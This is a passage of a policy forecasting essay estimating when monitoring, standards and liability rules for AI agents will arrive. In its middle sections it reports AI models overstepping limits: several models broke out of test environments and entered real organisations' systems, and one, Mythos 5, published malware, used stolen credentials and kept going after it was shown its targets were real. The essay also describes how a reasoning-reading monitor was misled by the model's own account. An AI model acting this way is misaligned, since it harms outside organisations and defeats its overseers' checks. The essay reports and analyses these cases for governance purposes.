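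However, the NCSC found no new weaknesses among those that attackers exploited, and it judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The software is also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though later versions may not be. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached a similar view in an alert of 30 November, saying that the techniques are the same but attackers can use them faster and against more organisations (described in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Preventable attacks may still succeed, because many companies don't follow good practice, such as giving agents only the access they need.

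Most recorded flaws are also never exploited, and neither of two recent accounts shows exploitation outpacing discovery. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers exploited about 1.4% of them (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). That share has stayed steady, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. British officials are more cautious. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported at the start of November that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries.

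### How long operators take to notice

Defenders have not sped up in the same way. The median time to detection in Mandiant's data rose by three days in 2025. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working under false identities. But companies were the first to notice break-ins in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

The break-ins by AI models disclosed in summer 2026 give a few detection times for agents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records from 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration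 had left the test machines connected.

Anthropic found the three incidents within two days of starting to look, but the earliest of them dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records it had missed in its first search.

Similarly, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

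The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was much quicker. Its agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. The institute stopped the tests and later that day disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

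| Incident | Began | Detected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July disclosures | April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| AISI's tests | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3 days |

Speed can't account for the longer delays. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic put each run at between 10 and 34 hours of active work. An engineer checking the logs every few hours could have interrupted any of the runs, but nobody was looking. Anthropic listed real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

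One incident does fit the worry about machine speed. During its run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, too little time for most companies to convene a meeting, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it.

Firms that use agents for ordinary work can check each action before it happens, which is a cheaper defence than rapid detection. Mascellino reports that 34.2% of EMA's respondents checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. An invoice agent with a standing permission can make hundreds of payments between reviews.

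### How long governments took to respond

On 16 October, 78 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the guidance the most detailed so far on securing the environments where developers test AI.

Seventy-eight days is quick for three agencies, but they had earlier work to draw on. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) came out on 21 July, before Anthropic began its search. By comparison, the SEC approved a binding rule 35 days after the flash crash.

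No legislature appears to have put a new duty into force because of the incidents. Some older duties might apply. California's SB 53 requires developers to report mostly incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it may well not cover a break-in in which a company lost some data. The EU's AI Act also has a reporting duty for the most capable models. Regulators have opened investigations under their existing powers, as they did with spam and social media.

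The response to criminal use of agents took about as long. ARTEX, a free agent tool for security testing, came out in July, and attackers were misusing it by August at the latest. The FBI, which dated the misuse to August, issued its first alert on 13 November, 10 to 15 weeks later. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that the government was late. Thomas wants companies to be warned of an attack seen at three others while they can still act. John Strand, who owns another security firm, thinks the agencies are doing exactly their job, which is to issue warnings like a weather station. Both can be right, since a warning can be useful even if it comes after attacks have begun.

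A faster rule might also have been worse. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour reckless and the model's reasoning biased towards finishing the task. A legislature that had acted on the July account would have written rules about network settings and failed to address the model's behaviour. Anthropic took 41 days to change its view, even with complete records and strong reasons to hurry, and an outside regulator would probably need longer.

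### Whether automated monitors shorten the lag

People can't read everything that agents do. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per flagged record, a person would need about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work, to do the same review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

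Anthropic then tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

- Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.
- The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- The filters that approve or block actions in its coding agent would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious of the three, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated.

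The last result matters most for oversight because a monitor that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Monitors that look at what leaves the network, as AISI's did, don't have this weakness. The developer ran all of these tests on incidents it already knew about, so they provide little evidence of how often the monitors would miss a new kind of failure or interrupt legitimate work.

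Automated defences can also give attackers a way in. One of the 15 computers that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company whose scanner was checking new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

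US agencies nevertheless want more automation. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covers CISA's request, and *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends automatic containment but wants a person to approve payments. But containment can also do harm. Thomas gives the example of somebody at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water. Disconnecting a pump may do far more harm than pausing a futures market for five seconds, and software that does it by mistake will soon be switched off.

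Better monitors would greatly reduce the harm done in each year of lag. They would not end the lag by themselves, because voluntary monitors don't count as effective oversight however well they work, but they could shorten it indirectly. Regulators find it easier to require something that already exists and is cheap, as they did with trading halts, so a good commercial monitor might bring a binding rule forward by a few years. This has not yet happened with agents.

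There is even less evidence that AI can speed up the writing of rules. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend laws. It expected to cut the time by up to 70%, but that was a target, not a measured result. Even with a 70% cut in drafting time, NIST's latest identity guidelines would have taken more than three years. They took two and a half years to reach a full draft and another two and a half to become final, so the cut would have saved 21 months.

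Much of the remaining time is deliberate, so that people can comment on a draft and companies can prepare. AI could also slow the process by making it easy for every interested party to submit long comments.

### Where the historical record still holds

The base rates for the lag should stay as last adjusted, with a median of about ten years for monitoring and no change for standards or liability. The official response in 2026 looks much like earlier ones, with quick warnings and investigations but no new binding duty so far. Nothing in it suggests that machine-speed action makes legislatures faster or slower.

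The record is a poor guide to which controls will work, because many older rules depend on a person who can intervene, such as a driver or a clerk who notices an odd invoice. With agents, that person is often the bottleneck. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud business conducted with 154 executives. Some of their organisations applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. Human review still suits actions that are rare, valuable and able to wait, which is presumably why the FBI kept it for payments. For other actions, requiring a person to approve each step will probably create a queue or a habit of clicking "allow". Automated trading is the best precedent because brokers must run their checks in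 software before sending an order.

Copying is a bigger departure from most of the past cases than speed is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of Anthropic's own incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so these were not independent accidents.

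Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms have one, at different times, and investigators can learn from each. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and the fault lies there, there is a 99% chance that none fails that year and a 1% chance that they all fail at once. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but when the fault is shared, a regulator who waits for a first incident gets less warning and faces a far larger incident. The closest historical precedent for such a shared failure is Mirai's spread through connected devices.

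Shared models are also easier to repair than cameras or cars, because a developer can update or withdraw a model it hosts for every customer. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials and two newer models did so in about 30%, which is an improvement but still far too high. Software that anyone can copy doesn't have this advantage. ARTEX's removal from GitHub on 8 October didn't stop it from spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels up to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal, though some belong to researchers.

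The historical record is the poorest guide when harm is irreversible. In nearly all of the past cases, oversight came after an incident, and society could absorb the losses while it learned. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash, and Visa refunded fraudulent charges. Some of what agents do can also be undone. The four Opus 4.7 runs deleted records, which a company with backups can restore, but they also copied data, which can't be reversed. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to a loss on a national scale. For an agent that could cause such a loss, the ten-year median is still a rough estimate of when to expect effective monitoring, but it gives no reason to think that waiting that long is safe. New medicines and early British passenger flights needed approval before use because waiting was unsafe, and the most dangerous uses of agents may need it too.

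## Writing, scoring and updating the forecast

With a ten-year lag from August 2026, effective monitoring of agents in firms would arrive in August 2036. That date is the middle of a wide range, and standards and liability need separate dates.

### Combining the pieces

The start date is August 2026, when about a tenth of US employer businesses probably had somebody using an agent for work. No comparable estimate exists for the European Union, so the forecast uses the same date there. Coding agents reached mass deployment ten months earlier, but the same laws will probably cover them and other agents. The forecast therefore uses the same end dates for coding agents, which makes their lag ten months longer.

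The base rate has to allow for the time agents have already waited. If S(t) is again the probability that oversight is still missing after t years, the chance that a technology that has already waited t years will wait at least s more is:

S(t + s) / S(t)

Coding agents have gone 1.2 years without an effective standard. At 1.2 years, S for the eight historical cases is 0.875, because only aircraft had a standard by then. At ten years, S is 0.500. The chance that coding agents will still lack a standard in October 2035 is therefore 0.500/0.875, or 57%, and the chance that they will have one is 43%. The result is the same for agents in firms, except that the ten years end in August 2036.

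The correction grows with time. If coding agents still have no effective standard in October 2035, the chance that they will go another 19 years without one is 0.250/0.500, or 50%. A long wait is a reason to expect the wait to continue for longer, although only four of the eight cases lasted more than ten years and two of those are unfinished.

For monitoring, the adjustments for adoption speed and machine speed reduce the median lag from 13 years to about ten. But the ten-year figure combines jurisdictions. The only enforced monitoring rule for social media is European, so treating the United States separately leaves the social media case unfinished and raises the 13-year median to 14. Reasonable separate forecasts are 2035 for the EU and 2037 for the United States.

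For the six technologies that had to wait for monitoring, the wait was 3 to 21 years, which gives a range of August 2029 to August 2047. A seventh wait has only a 71% chance (5/7) of falling between the shortest and longest of those six, so an 80% range should end a little later, at about 2050.

The forecast date for standards depends much more on judgement. The historical curve is flat between year 10 and year 29, so raising the chance of a standard within ten years from 43% to 50% moves the median from 2055 to 2036. The argument for raising it is that agents depend on a few companies. For a reader who finds that unconvincing, 2055 is the better estimate.

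Only outsiders whose losses are purely financial still lack an effective liability rule. The base rate, which comes from cars alone, gives a 25% chance that they will have one by 2045. An estimate of 40% seems more reasonable, because agents handle payments and contracts, so such losses will reach courts more often than they did with earlier software. The median date is still after 2050. The EU could have an effective rule first, since one directive can bind 27 countries, while US liability law is mostly state law.

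| Kind of oversight | US median | US 80% range | EU median | EU 80% range | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2037 | 2030 to 2050 | 2035 | 2029 to 2050 | Data for the lag, judgement for the split |
| Standards in wide use | 2036 | 2030 to after 2050 | 2036 | 2030 to after 2050 | Judgement |
| Liability for injuries, property damage and a firm's own payments | Already in place | None | Already in place | None | Existing law |
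| Liability to outsiders who lose only money | After 2050 | 2034 to no end date | After 2050 | 2032 to no end date | Judgement |

The start date also rests partly on judgement.

### How the dates move

| Scenario | Monitoring, US | Monitoring, EU | Standards, both | Liability to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 2037 | 2035 | 2036 | After 2050 |
| Mass deployment dated two years later | 2039 | 2037 | 2038 | After 2050 |
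| Disaster in 2027 | 2032 | 2031 | 2033 | About 2045 |
| Governments postpone by two more years | 2038 | 2037 | 2037 | After 2050 |

Dating mass deployment to August 2028 moves the forecast dates by two years at most. A careful forecaster would probably move them by less, because correcting the adoption figures wouldn't change when NIST finishes a draft or when the EU's duties start.

A disaster here means a failure by an agent that kills dozens of people or costs many billions of dollars. The dates in that row are a judgement, but the state laws that followed the ChoicePoint scandal show that legislators can respond quickly when they have something to copy. Congress already has draft AI bills. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. It appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed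 the break-in at Hugging Face.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing and on liability, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). President Trump opposes mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Without a crisis, Congress could probably pass binding rules before 2029 only by attaching them to a bill it must pass anyway.

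Postponement would affect Europe more because Europe has more duties to postpone, but it need not affect all of them. Skadden's *AI Act State of Play* (2026) notes that the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties left its transparency duties on their original schedule. In the United States, delay is more likely to come from a federal law that stops states from acting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that would restrict state rules for three years but also create a federal duty to report serious incidents.

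### Questions that a stranger could resolve

Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 until 2036, so it needs shorter-term questions whose answers are evidence for or against it. Each question needs a deadline, a public source and a threshold that leaves little room for argument.

Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is a good example to follow, though few people have traded on it. For damage to count, an agent must cause a company worth more than $10 billion to lose over $1 billion, go bankrupt or lose half its market value. Insiders must have started the agent without meaning harm. After a trader asked about faulty code, the market's author added that damage doesn't count if a person approved the code that caused it.

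Even careful wording can exclude an event that many people would expect to count. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

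These seven questions follow from the forecast:

| Question | Threshold for "yes" | Deadline | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will US federal law require companies to report AI incidents? | A bill becomes law with a reporting deadline and a penalty | 31 December 2028 | Congress.gov | 25% |
| Will the EU's high-risk duties for stand-alone systems start on time? | No published amendment moves the date | 2 December 2027 | Official Journal of the EU | 80% |
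| Will companies register high-risk AI in the EU's database? | At least 100 systems listed | 30 June 2028 | The database | 50% |
| Will there be a testable security standard for agents? | NIST, ISO/IEC or a European standards body publishes final requirements and a way to check them | 30 June 2028 | The body's list of publications | 50% |
| Will a card network settle who pays for agents' purchases? | A Visa or Mastercard dispute rule names AI agents and assigns the loss | 31 December 2027 | The networks' published rules | 40% |
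| Will a court compensate an outsider who lost only money? | A final US or EU judgment awards at least 10,000 dollars or euros for an agent's action | 31 December 2029 | The published judgment | 35% |
| Will AI use by US firms keep growing fast? | At least 35% of firms in any one survey | Surveys ending by 31 December 2027 | Census Bureau's business survey | 45% |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, is a candidate for the first question. It would make large developers publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that three of the four triggers for reporting require no harm. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee,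 where the House sent it on 23 July.

The database question measures coverage, which most questions about laws leave out. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission had postponed the database until the second half of 2027, so it may have few entries by June 2028.

The card-network question comes from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which makes the prediction without a probability, so this estimate starts from the report's track record. Of 69 past predictions it has graded, 33 (48%) came true in full, but only two of the latest ten did. Visa imposed its own security programme within 18 months of the CD Universe theft, which makes the prediction more likely than those recent results suggest, so 40% seems about right.

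The last question tests the adoption curve. At the end of 2027, adoption reaches about 38% of firms on the curve with a 100% ceiling, about 35% with a 50% ceiling and about 29% with a 30% ceiling, so the result should help to choose between the curves.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. If Congress passes no reporting law by the end of 2028, the 25% forecast scores (0.25 − 0)², or about 0.06. If it does pass one, the forecast scores (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than someone who did that. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to compare AI systems with human forecasters.

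Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 25% and reports 25% can expect a score of 0.19. Reporting 10% to sound more decisive raises the expected score to 0.21, which is worse.

With only seven questions, one surprise can dominate the average score. Comparing the scores of two people who answered the same questions is more informative than either score alone.

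### Signs that should move the estimate

- A law that makes firms report incidents involving agents, with a penalty for silence, would bring the monitoring date forward more than anything else short of a disaster.
- An insurer that refused to cover a firm's agents without logs or spending limits would bring monitoring and standards forward, especially if its competitors did the same.
- A final identity standard would matter if a large buyer, such as the US government, then required it. The final text alone should move the date very little.
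- Faster detection would show that monitoring works in practice. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.
- Another postponement in Europe, or a US law that overrides state rules without replacing them, would push the dates back.

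The number of reported incidents is a poor indicator, whether it rises or falls. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Reports might therefore fall because there are fewer incidents or because companies' lawyers have become more cautious about reporting them.

Identity has the most developed components. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points to software that already gives programs cryptographic identities in live systems. It also cites a survey by Keyfactor, which sells digital identity products, in which 85% of cybersecurity professionals expected identities for agents to be as common as those for people and machines within five years. That would be several years before 2036, but these identities wouldn't meet the test unless someone checked them against a standard.

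Bayes' rule shows how far one sign should move the forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States will have effective monitoring by the end of 2032. In the futures where it does, Congress passes a reporting law by the end of 2028 with a probability of 70%. In the other futures the probability is 14%. Together these give the 25% in the first question. If the law passes:

P(effective by 2032, given the law) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.80) = 0.140 / 0.252 = 56%

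The median would then move from 2037 to about 2032. If the deadline passes without a law, the same rule gives 0.060/0.748, or 8%. Forecasters often forget this second update because no event on the day reminds them to make it. The 70% and the 14% are judgements. A law that covered only the largest developers, as the FRONTIER bill does, would justify a smaller rise.

### Other published forecasts

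Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when agents will come under effective oversight. The closest forecasts cover incidents, single laws and pledges. Metaculus, which combines volunteers' predictions, has questions such as *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* It also lists a question on AI malfunctions alongside *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). Manifold, a play-money market, includes *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* Kalshi uses real money, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows Kalshi's price.

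| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US, UK or EU restricts an initial AI release | 2030 | 50% (both groups) | June 2026 |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction kills at least 1,000 people or costs $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% | Undated |
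| Manifold | AI causes losses of $1 billion or 100 deaths | End of 2027 | 45% | October 2025 |
| Manifold | Agent seriously damages a large company | End of 2026 | 21% | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | One of three chief executives commits to limits on AI autonomy | End of 2026 | 10% | July 2026 |
| ClearMarket (Kalshi price) | US law restricts AI | End of 2026 | 17% | June 2026 |
| Manifold | US law overrides state AI laws | 3 January 2027 | 38% | November 2025 |

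The forecasts of a disaster contradict one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25% chance that the major event in its survey, if it occurs at all, will come by 2031. Given a 62% chance that it occurs, that is roughly 16% overall. The Metaculus forecast for a much larger disaster by the same date is 40%. Almost any disaster that met the larger threshold would also meet the smaller one, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

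For 2027 alone, the institute's figures imply a chance of about 3%. On Manifold, the chance was 25% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027, so if 2026 ends without such an event, the chance for 2027 is 0.20/0.75, or 27%. Manifold's threshold for losses is a hundred times lower than the institute's, which explains much of the gap. The central forecast uses about 10%.

The institute's 50% probability of a restricted release by 2030 is compatible with effective monitoring arriving in 2035 or later. A government can restrict one model with a single order, much as the SEC halted trading in single stocks, but effective monitoring has to reach most of the firms that use agents.

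Low forecasts have done better on legislation. Metaculus gave a 1% chance of a federal AI regulation bill before 2026, and none passed. That question was listed beside *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). The 38% forecast for a law overriding state rules now looks far too high with a month to go. The Kalshi price also deserves little weight, since traders had staked only about $7,100 in total.

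Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that AI benchmark progress was faster than participants in its large tournament expected. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will tend to underestimate the lag, even if they are right to doubt that the legislature will act.

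Experts on European policy seem to share that doubt. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 of them in two rounds in mid-2024. Of the 22 in the first round, 81% thought AI would likely develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second round, more respondents rated money and staff for enforcement as important than any feature of the AI Act's design. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but its ten-year horizon ends in 2034, just before the central date for monitoring in the EU.

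### Common errors

The most common error is to count announcements as oversight, which would have been easy to do in 2026. In June a House bill proposed requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then appointed an official to design the disclosure process.

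A law may take effect years after it passes. PhilippSchoenegger's Metaculus question *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) resolved on 21 May 2024, but the Act's high-risk duties are now due to begin three and a half years after that.

Forecasters also mix up start dates. The ten-year lag runs from mass deployment, so someone who adds it to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 will expect effective monitoring in 2032, nearly four years too early.

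Ignoring unfinished cases has a larger effect. For standards, it would move the unadjusted date from early 2046 to August 2035.

Giving one number for all three lags hides the most information. Ten years is about right for monitoring, far too long for injuries, and probably decades too short for a supplier that loses money because a stranger's agent cancelled its order.
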